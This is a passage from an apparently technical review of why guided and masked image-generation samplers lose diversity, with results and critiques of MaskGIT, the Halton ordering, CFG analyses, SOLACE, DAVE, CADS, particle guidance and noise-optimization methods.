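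Karczewski and colleagues link an image's density to the number of ways it can vary locally. A detailed image can vary in many ways, so its probability is spread over more possibilities. When they blurred photographs of faces, the density always rose, and it rose more with stronger blurring. Images with higher density also compressed to smaller files, with a correlation of 97%. But most of the 1,344 images in that test were blurred, so the correlation might be weaker for ordinary photographs.

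Karras and colleagues had attributed part of guidance's success to its removal of low-density outliers. The density experiments indicate that a good sampler must also avoid the highest densities. In a test with four clusters of points, changing the threshold raised density but reduced variety. On photographs, higher density did not improve fidelity, so losing variety doesn't guarantee better pictures.

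CFG probably avoids this problem because its target, the tilted distribution, favors pictures that have a higher probability density with the prompt than without it. A gray picture has a high density either way, so guidance gives it little advantage.

### Filling in the surest tokens first

Token-based models calculate a probability for every token, which makes their confidence easy to use. *MaskGIT* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a masked model that represents a 256×256-pixel image as 256 tokens and fills them in with only about eight steps.

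1. The model predicts token probabilities for every blank position.
2. The sampler draws a token at each of these positions.
3. It keeps the tokens that had the highest probabilities and blanks out the others.
4. It repeats the process with the kept tokens as context, keeping only a few per step at first and many more toward the end.

Although the sampler draws each token from the predicted probabilities, keeping only the most confident ones biases the result toward likely tokens. Suppose there are four independent positions, and each should show plain sky 60% of the time and cloud 40% of the time. Filling all four at once gives 60% sky on average. If the sampler instead keeps only the most confident token at each step and redraws the rest, the first token it keeps is cloud only if all four draws are cloud, which happens 2.6% of the time. After four steps, the average share of sky is 84%.

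The effect resembles sampling at a lower temperature. Hayakawa, Takida and colleagues (2025) show mathematically in *Demystifying MaskGIT Sampler and Beyond* that MaskGIT's sampler contains an implicit temperature mechanism.

The example also suggests why extra steps can do harm, since each one is another chance to discard less likely tokens. With MaskGIT's default schedule, Chang and colleagues got the best FID with 8 to 12 steps and worse results with more. They suspect that too many steps make the model less likely to keep lower-confidence tokens, which reduces variety.

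Confidence also depends on position. *Partition Generative Modeling* (2025) explains that it is usually highest right beside tokens the model has already placed, so the chosen tokens cluster together. A patch of sky makes more sky next to it easy to predict, while a bird would be hard to predict anywhere. Placing the most confident tokens first therefore probably favors simple patterns that continue what is already there. *UNCAGE* (2025) points out that a masked model, unlike a diffusion model, cannot revise a token once it has placed it.

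Masked models can still produce more varied samples than the alternatives. On ImageNet at 256 pixels, MaskGIT had a recall of 0.51, compared with 0.26 for an autoregressive model that used the same tokens and 0.28 for BigGAN-deep. Its precision was 0.80, slightly above the autoregressive model's 0.78 but below BigGAN-deep's 0.87.

### Spreading the tokens out

Besnier, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Halton Scheduler for Masked Generative Image Transformer*, trace a second problem to the clustering. The model predicts each position separately, so tokens drawn in the same step don't take one another into account. Suppose two neighboring tokens should match, both black or both white with equal chance. If the sampler draws them in the same step, they clash half the time. If it draws them in different steps, the second can follow the first. The expected error of a step is the mutual information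 of its tokens, the amount that they reveal about each other:

$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(p(X_1,\dots,X_n)\,\Big\|\,\prod_i p(X_i)\Big)$$

where all probabilities take the tokens already placed into account. Here it is log 2. Nearby tokens usually share more information than distant ones, so Besnier and colleagues spread out the tokens within each step.

Their scheduler visits positions in a fixed order, taken from a Halton sequence, regardless of confidence. This sequence covers an area evenly, and consecutive points tend to be far apart. If the image's width and height are both 1, the first four points are (1/2, 1/3), (1/4, 2/3), (3/4, 1/9) and (1/8, 4/9). Using this order requires no retraining and adds no computation.

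The table compares three orders on ImageNet, all with 32 steps.

| Model | Order | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 484 million parameters, 256 pixels | Confidence | 7.5 | 227 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| | Random | 9.7 | 196 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| | Halton | 5.3 | 229 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 705 million parameters, 256 pixels | Confidence | 5.9 | 301 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| | Random | 6.3 | 276 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
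| | Halton | 3.7 | 280 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 246 million parameters, 512 pixels | Confidence | 8.4 | 181 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| | Random | 10.5 | 174 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| | Halton | 6.1 | 184 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

For two of the models, the Halton order raised recall by 0.07 or 0.08 over the confidence order without lowering precision, so the variety lost under the confidence order brought no gain in precision. The 705-million-parameter model still showed a trade-off, with the Halton order raising recall by 0.14 but lowering precision by 0.06. However, the paper is inconsistent about this model. One of its graphs shows the confidence order with an FID of about 10 at 32 steps, and 5.9 only with far fewer steps.

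Choosing tokens in random order gave a worse FID than choosing them by confidence for all three models, so dropping confidence is not enough. The tokens also have to be well spread out. The Halton order's advantage also depends on the number of steps. With 12 steps, the 705-million-parameter model's recall was 0.50 with the Halton order and 0.49 with confidence.

Besnier and colleagues also found that the original MaskGIT code adds random noise to the confidence scores, a step that is missing from the MaskGIT paper. The noise changes which tokens the sampler keeps, but not the values of those tokens. It reduces the clustering without removing it.

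On a text-to-image model tested with COCO captions, the Halton order improved every measure compared with confidence-based ordering. FID fell from 31.5 to 28.8, while precision rose from 0.59 to 0.61, recall from 0.43 to 0.47, and the CLIP score from 25.4 to 25.7. Backgrounds also look more varied in the example pictures, but none of these metrics measures diversity among images generated from the same prompt. Later research on masked models, such as *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026), has adopted the Halton order.

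### Features that set a class apart

Guidance increases how confidently a sample can be recognized. Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, found that classifier guidance and CFG both push samples away from decision boundaries, where one class blends into another. But this doesn't explain which features of an image change. Most theories of guidance study isotropic Gaussians (bell curves with equal spread in every direction) or one-dimensional data, and *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) notes that these leave out much of the structure of natural images.

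Li, Wang and Qu (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Mechanisms of Classifier-Free Guidance*, give each class its own average and its own pattern of variation. They replace the network with the best possible linear denoiser, which makes the effect of guidance easy to calculate. Take a single feature with mean $m_c$ and standard deviation $s_c$ within the class, and mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ over all pictures. At noise level $\sigma$, if the noisy picture has the value $z$ for this feature, the difference between the predictions with and without the class is

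$$(1-k)(m_c-m) + (k_c-k)(z-m_c), \qquad k=\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}, \quad k_c=\frac{s_c^2}{s_c^2+\sigma^2}$$

CFG exaggerates this difference, with three effects:

- The first term pushes every picture in the same direction, toward whatever distinguishes the average member of the class. For leopards, that would include spots.
- If a feature varies more within the class than among pictures in general, $k_c - k$ is positive and guidance amplifies it. The contrast of the spots might be such a feature, since most pictures have no spots at all.
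- If a feature varies less within the class than in general, $k_c - k$ is negative and guidance suppresses it. Background color might be an example.

For instance, suppose the contrast of the spots has a standard deviation of 2 among leopards and 1 among all pictures, and these values are reversed for background color. If we ignore the first term and take a noisy picture that is 1 above the leopard average on both features at $\sigma = 1$, the model without guidance estimates that the clean picture is 0.8 above average in contrast and 0.5 above average in background color. Guidance at $w = 4$ more than doubles the contrast estimate, to 1.7, and moves the background estimate below average, to −0.4.

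Amplification alone would make pictures more varied, so the loss of variety comes from suppression. Suppression must also be the stronger effect overall, because the variance of a feature over all pictures equals its average variance within classes plus the variance between class averages. The average variance within classes therefore can't exceed the overall variance, and $k_c - k$, averaged over classes, is never positive. Guided pictures keep the features that identify the subject, often in exaggerated form, but vary less in many of their other features.

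Li and colleagues found that CFG on trained diffusion models, which are nonlinear, behaved much like the linear version over a wide range of noise levels. The two diverged at low noise, where fine details form.

Strengthening distinctive features during training has a similar drawback. *MCLR* (2026) compares two such training methods on synthetic data with known classes. Both reduced the share of samples that looked like the wrong class, but at high strengths they could distort the distribution within each class.

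### Training a model on its own confidence

In *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, Kim and Cho (2026) report a case where rewarding a model for confidence did not make its pictures more alike. Their method, SOLACE, trains a model using its own confidence as the reward, without any outside scorer.

1. The model generates 16 pictures for a prompt.
2. The training code adds known noise to each finished picture, using eight noise patterns at several noise levels.
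3. The model predicts the added noise, given the same prompt.
4. The smaller the squared error, the higher the picture's reward, which is $-\log(\text{error})$ averaged over noise levels.
5. Flow-GRPO makes high-reward pictures more probable.

The idea is that a model trained on huge numbers of real images should remove noise more easily from a good picture that fits the prompt. In an example from Kim and Cho, pictures made with more steps and with CFG looked better and earned higher rewards.

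The next table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Diversity is the average distance between the CLIP embeddings of 64 pictures for each of 50 prompts.

| Measure | Original | With SOLACE |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy of written text | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| CLIPScore | 0.282 | 0.288 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.36 | 5.39 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| Diversity | 0.9519 | 0.9545 |

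Alignment with the prompt improved, and diversity stayed the same or rose slightly. CLIPScore on a separate set of rare combinations barely changed (0.2752 to 0.2746), so the model didn't seem to replace unusual subjects with common ones.

Kim and Cho explain that the reward measures how consistently the model can denoise a picture for its prompt and does not directly encourage a narrower range of pictures. A corgi seen from the side and one seen from the front can both be easy to denoise, so both can earn a high reward. They also credit the drift penalty with helping to preserve variety.

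This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because even a small reward advantage can make one kind of picture dominate. Another reason may be that SOLACE trains only the last 60% of the sampling steps. Liu and colleagues traced most of the change in diversity to the early steps, so SOLACE may leave most compositions unchanged.

The diversity scores are hard to interpret. CLIP distances between pictures from the same prompt were about 0.04 to 0.22 in the other studies described above, so a value of 0.95 suggests a different scale or calculation. Kim and Cho also give no margin of error for the difference of 0.0026.

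Without its safeguards, SOLACE collapsed into blank or textureless pictures as its confidence rose sharply. This happened when Kim and Cho trained more than 60% of the steps or generated the training pictures without CFG. Added noise is very easy to identify in textureless pictures, so they earn high rewards. The drift penalty alone did not prevent the collapse.

These failures resemble those in the density experiments because SOLACE's reward is closely related to density. The standard lower bound on a diffusion model's log-density is a weighted average of the same kind of noise-prediction error that the reward uses. A small push toward higher density improved the images, but a large one destroyed them.

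### Prompts that return the same picture

Some prompts collapse on a model, meaning that it produces nearly the same image whatever the seed. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses these prompts to identify stolen models. A model's owner keeps a list of prompts that collapse on it, then checks whether they also collapse on a suspect model. Prompts that collapsed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 mostly did not collapse on version 2.1, and vice versa.

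Earlier research had linked this behavior to memorization, in which a model reproduces particular training images, and had identified duplicated training data as one cause. Huang and colleagues found that collapsing prompts are heavily concentrated among training examples with unusually low loss, which means the model predicts their noise very accurately. SOLACE rewards nearly the same kind of accuracy, but here the accuracy is high because the model saw these examples in training.

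Memorization can also reduce diversity, even without guidance, distillation or reward. Suppose a training set has 1,000 images with the same caption, and 990 of them are copies of one photograph. A perfect model at $w = 1$ would return that photograph 99% of the time. Each picture would have high fidelity, and the lack of variety would accurately reflect the data. The remedy is therefore to remove duplicates before training rather than to change the sampler. But memorization can't explain why ordinary prompts lose variety as $w$ rises, because their pictures still differ at $w = 1$.

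### Captioning and redrawing in a loop

Hintze and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Language-Image Generation Loops Converge to Generic Visual Motifs*, ran two models in a loop. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a prompt, a second model described the picture, and Stable Diffusion XL drew a new one from the description. The loops started from varied prompts but ended in a small set of generic motifs, such as stormy lighthouses and grand interiors.

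A caption leaves out most of a picture's details, so an image model that regenerates the picture from the caption has to fill them in, usually with common ones. Even a weak bias toward common subjects can remove most of the unusual ones over many rounds of captioning and regeneration. Suppose that in each round, an unusual subject has a 5% chance of turning into a common one, and a common subject has a 0.1% chance of turning into an unusual one. After one round, 95% of the unusual subjects remain. After 100 rounds, only 2.5% of the pictures that started with an unusual subject show one.

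The loops therefore reveal a bias that might be too small to notice in a single picture. They measure how variety across prompts disappears as the pictures lose their connection to the original prompts, which is different from per-prompt diversity. The captioning model also contributes to the drift, so the experiment can't show how much of it comes from the image model. Someone who writes a new prompt for each picture avoids this build-up of bias, but people who train new models on generated pictures and captions may not.

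## Early convergence across seeds, and attempts to undo it

Several earlier experiments traced the loss of variety to the start of sampling, when the composition takes shape. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2026), in *Breaking the Lock-in*, found that the network contains a strong signal at this stage, and that this signal hardly depends on the seed.

### What the seeds have in common

Stable Diffusion 3 divides the noisy latent image into patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers, its features. A series of transformer blocks updates these features, and the last block's output gives the predicted velocity. Averaging the features over all patches gives a single list of numbers for the whole image.

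Kwon and colleagues ran 100 seeds per prompt and compared these averages at block 5, an early block. At the start of sampling, the averages were nearly the same for every seed. The average also held 51.2% of the features' energy (the sum of their squares). The table's last column shows how much the finished picture changed, in LPIPS, when the researchers weakened the average during those steps only.

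| Sampling steps | Similarity of averages across seeds | Share of energy | Change in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.975 | 51.2% | 0.717 |
| 12–16 | 0.893 | 30.4% | 0.113 |
| 24–27 | 0.756 | 29.8% | 0.095 |

Kwon and colleagues give two reasons for this convergence. First, at high noise the model's estimate is close to the average image for the prompt, whatever the seed. Averaging cancels out details whose positions vary between images but preserves overall color and brightness. Second, neural networks learn coarse patterns more readily than fine ones. The shared coarse signal therefore dominates early on, and they argue that it settles the layout before the seed can have much influence.

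However, part of the similarity comes from averaging. If a noise image has 4,096 patches, the average of its random values over all patches varies only 1/64 as much as a single value does, so the network's input already has almost the same average for every seed.

Early agreement among seeds also need not reduce variety. In the one-pixel example, the first estimates are all close to 0, yet different seeds still end at −3 and 3. For the final images to be similar, something else must keep the seeds together afterward. Guidance is one candidate, because it exaggerates the early pull toward the prompt's average, as in the first of Jin and colleagues' three stages.

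Kwon and colleagues offer a theorem about what happens later. If the averages for two seeds differ by at most $\epsilon$ at time $t^*$, where sampling runs from 0 to 1, they differ at the end by at most

$$\epsilon\,e^{L(1-t^*)}$$

where $L$ limits how fast two averages can move apart. This bound can be very loose. With $L = 10$ and $t^* = 0.15$, it allows the difference to grow almost 5,000-fold. The theorem also assumes that two pictures with the same average will keep the same average, however much their individual patches differ, and trained networks need not behave that way.

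### Weakening the shared average

To test their explanation, Kwon and colleagues developed DAVE, which changes the features $h_d$ of each patch $d$ as they leave one block:

$$h'_d = \alpha\mu + (h_d - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all patches and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If a feature has the values 0, 2 and 4 in three patches, the average is 2, and $\alpha = 0.5$ turns the values into −1, 1 and 3. This halves the average and keeps the differences between patches the same. In Stable Diffusion 3, halving the average at block 5 would cut the average's share of the energy from 51% to about 21%.

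DAVE acts only during the first 15% to 20% of sampling. It needs no retraining and adds almost no computation.

The pictures did become more varied, so early features have a causal effect on variety. There is weaker evidence that the shared average makes different seeds produce similar pictures. Almost any large disturbance early in sampling can change the composition, so a fair control would disturb some other part of the features by the same amount. In *Don't Settle at the Mode!*, Bhat, Parihar and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this control on FLUX.1-dev. They added random noise to the internal features without singling out the average, and variety also rose. Adding noise to the latent image mostly damaged the picture.

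Bhat and colleagues built a method on this result. During the first 20% of sampling, it pushes the features of a batch of pictures apart at the second of the model's 57 blocks, then passes them through the same block again to bring them closer to normal values. Their results support the view that early features control variety, but not the view that the average has a special role.

Two other results from Kwon and colleagues complicate their account. First, strengthening the average, with $\alpha$ above 1, hardly changed the pictures, although one might expect a stronger anchor to make them more alike. The researchers explain that the layout is already fixed by then. Second, weakening the average in blocks 1 to 3 of Stable Diffusion 3.5 mainly changed colors, while weakening it in block 0 often changed the size of the subject. The average may therefore carry several global properties, not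 just the layout.

### Lower guidance as the rival

The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 3.5, with ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The random version of DAVE picks the block at random from those where the seeds agree most.

| Sampling | FID | Precision | Recall | Vendi score | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, $w = 7$ | 22.23 | 0.860 | 0.259 | 1.71 | 0.295 |
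| Lower guidance, $w = 2$ | 17.13 | 0.814 | 0.511 | 2.05 | 0.286 |
| DAVE, fixed block | 20.74 | 0.809 | 0.649 | 2.33 | 0.290 |
| DAVE, random block | 17.57 | 0.859 | 0.542 | 2.50 | 0.294 |

Lowering the guidance scale alone gives the best FID and recovers much of the variety, so most of DAVE's advantage over the default is not evidence that it beats the ordinary trade-off.

The comparison with $w = 2$ is more informative, because its precision is almost the same as that of DAVE with a fixed block. DAVE has higher recall, a higher Vendi score and slightly better alignment. But low guidance has better FID, higher density (0.93 against 0.78) and slightly higher coverage (0.80 against 0.79). Bad pictures can raise recall but not coverage, so some of DAVE's extra recall may come from flawed pictures.

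The random version looks even better: it matches the default's precision and has the highest Vendi score. Some of its variety comes from the random choice of block, which can produce different pictures even from identical starting noise. That variety is useful to users, but it isn't evidence that the seed has regained its influence.

### A test for real progress

Any method that raises variety and lowers quality might only be another way of turning guidance down. The following test can distinguish such a method from one that improves the trade-off:

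1. Run the ordinary sampler at many guidance scales, from 1 to beyond the default, and plot quality against variety.
2. Run the new method on the same model and prompts, across the full range of its own settings.
3. Compare variety where the two curves have equal quality.

A new method improves the trade-off only if its samples are more varied than those on the guidance curve at equal quality. FID is a poor measure of quality here because it also rewards variety. Precision or human ratings of individual images are better, with alignment checked separately. Variety should be measured with a metric that the method does not optimize.

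Comparing a new method with the full range of guidance scales matters because the default can be a weak baseline. When Kwon and colleagues lowered the scale on FLUX.1-dev from 3.5 to 2, FID improved from 24.0 to 21.0, recall rose from 0.31 to 0.41 and the Vendi score rose from 1.88 to 2.09. Precision stayed at 0.822, and the CLIP score got slightly worse. A new method could therefore beat the default on FID, recall and Vendi score without doing better than a lower scale.

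Kwon and colleagues tested DAVE on Stable Diffusion 3 at four guidance scales from 3 to 10. It raised recall at every scale but lowered precision by 0.09 to 0.18. Precision stayed at or above 0.85 with ordinary sampling and below 0.80 with DAVE, so the results can't show which method gives higher recall at the same precision. The ordinary sampler's Vendi score also rose with guidance, from 2.54 to 4.19, which contradicts nearly every other study and makes these figures hard to trust.

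DAVE also trades fidelity for diversity. On COCO captions, extending it from the first 10% of sampling to the first 25% raised recall from 0.46 to 0.58 but lowered precision from 0.70 to 0.59. The loss of fidelity seems smallest on a distilled model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, where DAVE raised the Vendi score from 1.38 to 1.64 with the same CLIP score and lowered precision only from 0.816 to 0.798.

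### Adding noise to the prompt

Other methods also act mainly at the start of sampling. Sadat, Buhmann and colleagues (2024), in *CADS*, hide the prompt at first and then reveal it gradually. If $y$ is the prompt's embedding and $n$ is random noise, the model receives

$$\hat y = \sqrt{\gamma}\,y + s\sqrt{1-\gamma}\;n$$

where $s$ sets the strength of the noise. At first $\gamma$ is 0, so the embedding contains nothing but noise. It then rises steadily to 1, and the last part of sampling uses the clean prompt.

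When the prompt signal is pure noise, it carries no information about the picture, so the model should ignore it and follow the score for images in general. The seed can then influence the composition before the prompt narrows the options. Sadat and colleagues also tried lowering the guidance scale early in sampling instead of adding noise. That helped less, and they attribute the difference to the extra randomness in CADS.

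On DiT-XL/2 at 256 pixels, CADS improved FID from 20.8 to 9.5 at $w = 5$ and nearly doubled recall, from 0.32 to 0.62. But few people would choose $w = 5$ for this model, and the gain in FID was only about half a point at lower scales, from 2.27 with ordinary sampling at $w = 1.5$ to 1.70 with CADS at $w = 2$, its best result. At 512 pixels, CADS reached an FID of 2.31, close to the 2.40 that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues got from the same model by applying guidance only at middle noise levels.

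CADS does not transfer reliably to newer models. In Kwon and colleagues' ImageNet test on Stable Diffusion 3.5, it had an FID of 17.91 and a Vendi score of 2.09, almost the same as setting $w = 2$. On FLUX.1-dev, it raised FID from 24.01 to 39.97 and lowered the CLIP score from 0.290 to 0.269. Its Vendi score of 2.69 was the highest of any method in that comparison, so a weaker setting might have worsened FID and CLIP less.

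Vinograd, Achituve and Fetaya (2026), in *Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance*, tuned CADS more gently on FLUX.1-dev and found a different failure, in which the images looked good but strayed from the prompt. For "a chef's display of ingredients and pastry creations", CADS produced photorealistic burgers and no chef. The model apparently treated the noisy embedding as a different prompt rather than ignoring it. On Stable Diffusion XL and one FLUX.2 model, Vinograd and colleagues found no setting that added variety without a severe loss of prompt alignment.

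*TPSO* (Meng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the random noise with small offsets to the prompt's word embeddings, which produce several versions of the prompt. It optimizes the offsets so that the versions differ from one another while each stays at a set similarity to the original. Sampling starts with an altered version and returns to the original prompt over the first 40% of the steps.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5, with ten images per caption, this raised the Vendi score from 2.83 to 7.01, while CADS reached 4.36 in the same comparison. The CLIP score barely changed, but precision fell from 0.645 to 0.576.

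When Meng and colleagues reversed the schedule on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the altered prompt late instead of early, recall fell from 0.37 to 0.17. This supports the idea that variety depends on the early steps, without relying on manipulating the average feature. But as with prompt expansion, the variety comes from changing the prompt, so the method does not make the model respond more to the seed.

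### Pictures that repel each other

Particle guidance generates several pictures together and pushes them apart as they form. Vinograd and colleagues describe it as adding a force to each picture $x_i$ that points away from its neighbors:

$$-\nabla_{x_i}\sum_{j\ne i} k(x_i,x_j)$$

where $k$ is high when two pictures are similar. In the one-pixel example, suppose two samples are both heading for 3. An early push can send one of them to −3 instead. A late push can only move it off the peak, say to 3.4, where there are no real pictures.

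DiverseFlow, a related method, measures the variety of the whole batch with $\det K$, where $K$ is the matrix of similarities between pictures. This determinant is the squared volume that the pictures' feature vectors span. It is 1 when the pictures have nothing in common and 0 when any picture's vector is a linear combination of the others.

The determinant detects redundancy that an average over pairs misses. For example, if one picture has a similarity of 0.71 to each of two others, and those two have a similarity of 0 to each other, then the first is an exact blend of the others and the determinant is 0. If every pair instead has a similarity of 0.47, the average similarity is the same but the determinant is 0.54.

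Vinograd and colleagues compared several methods, including their own, EDDY, on FLUX.1-dev after tuning them to roughly equal variety. The table shows results for the middle of three levels of variety, with four pictures for each of 2,048 COCO captions.

| Method | DINO similarity (lower is more varied) | FID | CLIP score | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pictures | 0.707 | 20.5 | 25.6 | 6.43 |
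| Particle guidance | 0.568 | 46.1 | 24.4 | 5.72 |
| DiverseFlow | 0.588 | 88.9 | 23.7 | 4.78 |
| EDDY | 0.564 | 30.8 | 25.2 | 5.97 |
| CADS | 0.575 | 27.9 | 22.5 | 6.61 |

Particle guidance and DiverseFlow both caused visible artifacts. CADS kept the pictures attractive but lost the most prompt alignment. The FID here compares each method with the unmodified model's pictures, not with real photographs, so it would also penalize a method that restored missing kinds of picture. The CLIP and aesthetic scores do not have this problem, and both still fell for every method, except the aesthetic score for CADS.

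The table includes ordinary sampling at only one guidance scale, so it cannot show whether lower guidance would do as well. It might not on this model, since the Vendi score rose only from 1.68 to 1.73 when Kwon and colleagues lowered FLUX.1-dev's guidance scale to 2 on COCO captions.

EDDY is meant to avoid the artifacts by using a force that works like stirring, which moves individual particles without changing how densely they fill the space. Vinograd and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps and independent pictures, such a force leaves each picture's distribution intact but adds no variety. EDDY therefore links the starting noise by subtracting the batch average from each noise field and rescaling. With two pictures, the noise fields are exact opposites. The force can then add variety, but it can also distort each picture's distribution. Some of the gain in practice comes from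 the sampler's large steps and might disappear with smaller ones.

A batch can in principle become more varied without any change to the distribution of individual images. If a one-pixel model returns −3 and 3 equally often, two independent samples match half the time. Drawing the samples jointly could ensure that they always differ, while each is still equally likely to be −3 or 3. But this can do little for a model that has collapsed. If the model returns 3 in 99% of cases, two independent samples differ 1.98% of the time, and the best possible joint sampling raises this only to 2%. Any larger increase requires returning −3 more often than the model does.

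Repulsion does not always increase diversity. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Meng and colleagues found that particle guidance left recall at 0.006 and lowered the Vendi score from 2.83 to 2.56.

### Choosing the starting noise

Some methods leave the sampler alone and choose better noise before it starts, much like the noise optimization for distilled models described earlier. Kim, Um and Ye (2025), in *Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization*, work with the model's first estimate of each clean picture. They draw a batch of noise fields and adjust them to lower this loss:

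$$-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{f(\hat x_i,\,\hat x_i^{\text{start}})/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{f(\hat x_i,\,\hat x_j)/\tau}}$$

Here $B$ is the number of pictures, $f$ is the similarity between two estimates, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss varies with it. The numerator keeps each estimate close to its value before the adjustment, and the denominator pushes the estimates away from one another. The method does not decode any pictures or use an outside scorer.

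The changes were small. On Stable Diffusion XL, average similarity between pictures fell from 0.217 to 0.162. The Vendi score rose from 2.84 to 2.90, where the maximum was 3 because each prompt had only three pictures. PickScore fell from 0.225 to 0.224. When Kim and colleagues plotted variety against quality for several methods, theirs had better preference scores than CADS at equal variety.

*Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* applies the determinant to the same kind of starting noise. Its loss is $-\log\det K$, where $K$ is the matrix of similarities between pictures, plus a penalty for moving far from the original estimates. For two pictures with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1 - s^2$, so the push between them is proportional to $2s/(1-s^2)$. This push is about 75 times stronger at a similarity of 0.99 than at 0.5, so nearly identical pictures separate quickly and the push weakens as they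 do.

On Stable Diffusion 3, with five pictures per prompt, the Vendi score was 4.25 for ordinary noise, 4.32 for contrastive noise and 4.40 for the determinant method. ImageReward fell from 1.05 to 1.01 with the determinant method. Most of the method's gain over contrastive noise comes from parts other than the determinant. Replacing the determinant with a plain sum over pairs on Stable Diffusion 1.5 hardly changed the Vendi score, which went from 4.802 to 4.801. However, the gap between the full method and contrastive noise grew with batch size.

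To test whether the extra variety is useful, the same paper trained image classifiers to recognize 37 breeds of cat and dog from one real photograph and 16 generated pictures per breed. Accuracy was 52.2% with ordinary generated pictures and 54.2% with the determinant method. With eight real photographs per breed, both reached 71.8%. Classifier accuracy is better evidence of useful variety than a diversity score, because pictures that differed only in their errors would probably not have helped the classifier.

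Li, Liu and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Initialization is Half the Battle*, choose noise for each picture separately. Their method, DivIn, looks for starting noise $z$ where the prompt has little effect on the first estimate. It measures this effect as

$$U(z) = \|\hat x(z,c) - \hat x(z,\varnothing)\|$$

which is the size of the difference that CFG exaggerates. Noise with a low $U$ therefore gets a weaker initial push from guidance. DivIn aims at the usual bell curve for noise multiplied by $e^{-\tau U(z)}$, where $\tau$ now sets how strongly it favors low values. It moves toward this distribution with small updates:

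$$z' = z - \eta\,\big(\tau\nabla U(z) + z\big) + \sqrt{2\eta}\;\xi$$

The $\nabla U$ term lowers the prompt's effect, the $z$ term keeps the noise from growing too strong, and fresh noise $\xi$ stops different seeds from settling at the same point. The step size is $\eta$. One update is usually enough and adds about 3% to the sampling time.

Across 1,000 prompts, Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.4 between a prompt's average $U$ and the variety of its pictures, so prompts with a strong pull tend to give similar pictures. Because this correlation compares prompts, it does not show that seeds with a lower $U$ give more varied pictures for a given prompt. The generation results are more direct evidence for that claim.

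| Stable Diffusion 1.4, ImageNet prompts | Recall | Vendi score | Precision | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.503 | 4.27 | 0.833 | 16.70 |
| DivIn | 0.569 | 4.69 | 0.825 | 16.16 |
| Guidance in an interval | 0.564 | 4.59 | 0.826 | 15.53 |
| Both | 0.576 | 4.73 | 0.825 | 15.88 |

DivIn increased variety with a very small loss of precision. But applying guidance only in an interval gave almost the same recall and precision with a better FID. Combining the two added little, which is consistent with both methods weakening the early effect of guidance. On text prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, interval guidance raised the Vendi score from 1.80 to 1.96, while DivIn raised it to 1.86. Alignment and ImageReward were slightly lower with interval guidance, so the two methods may offer much the same trade-off between fidelity and diversity.
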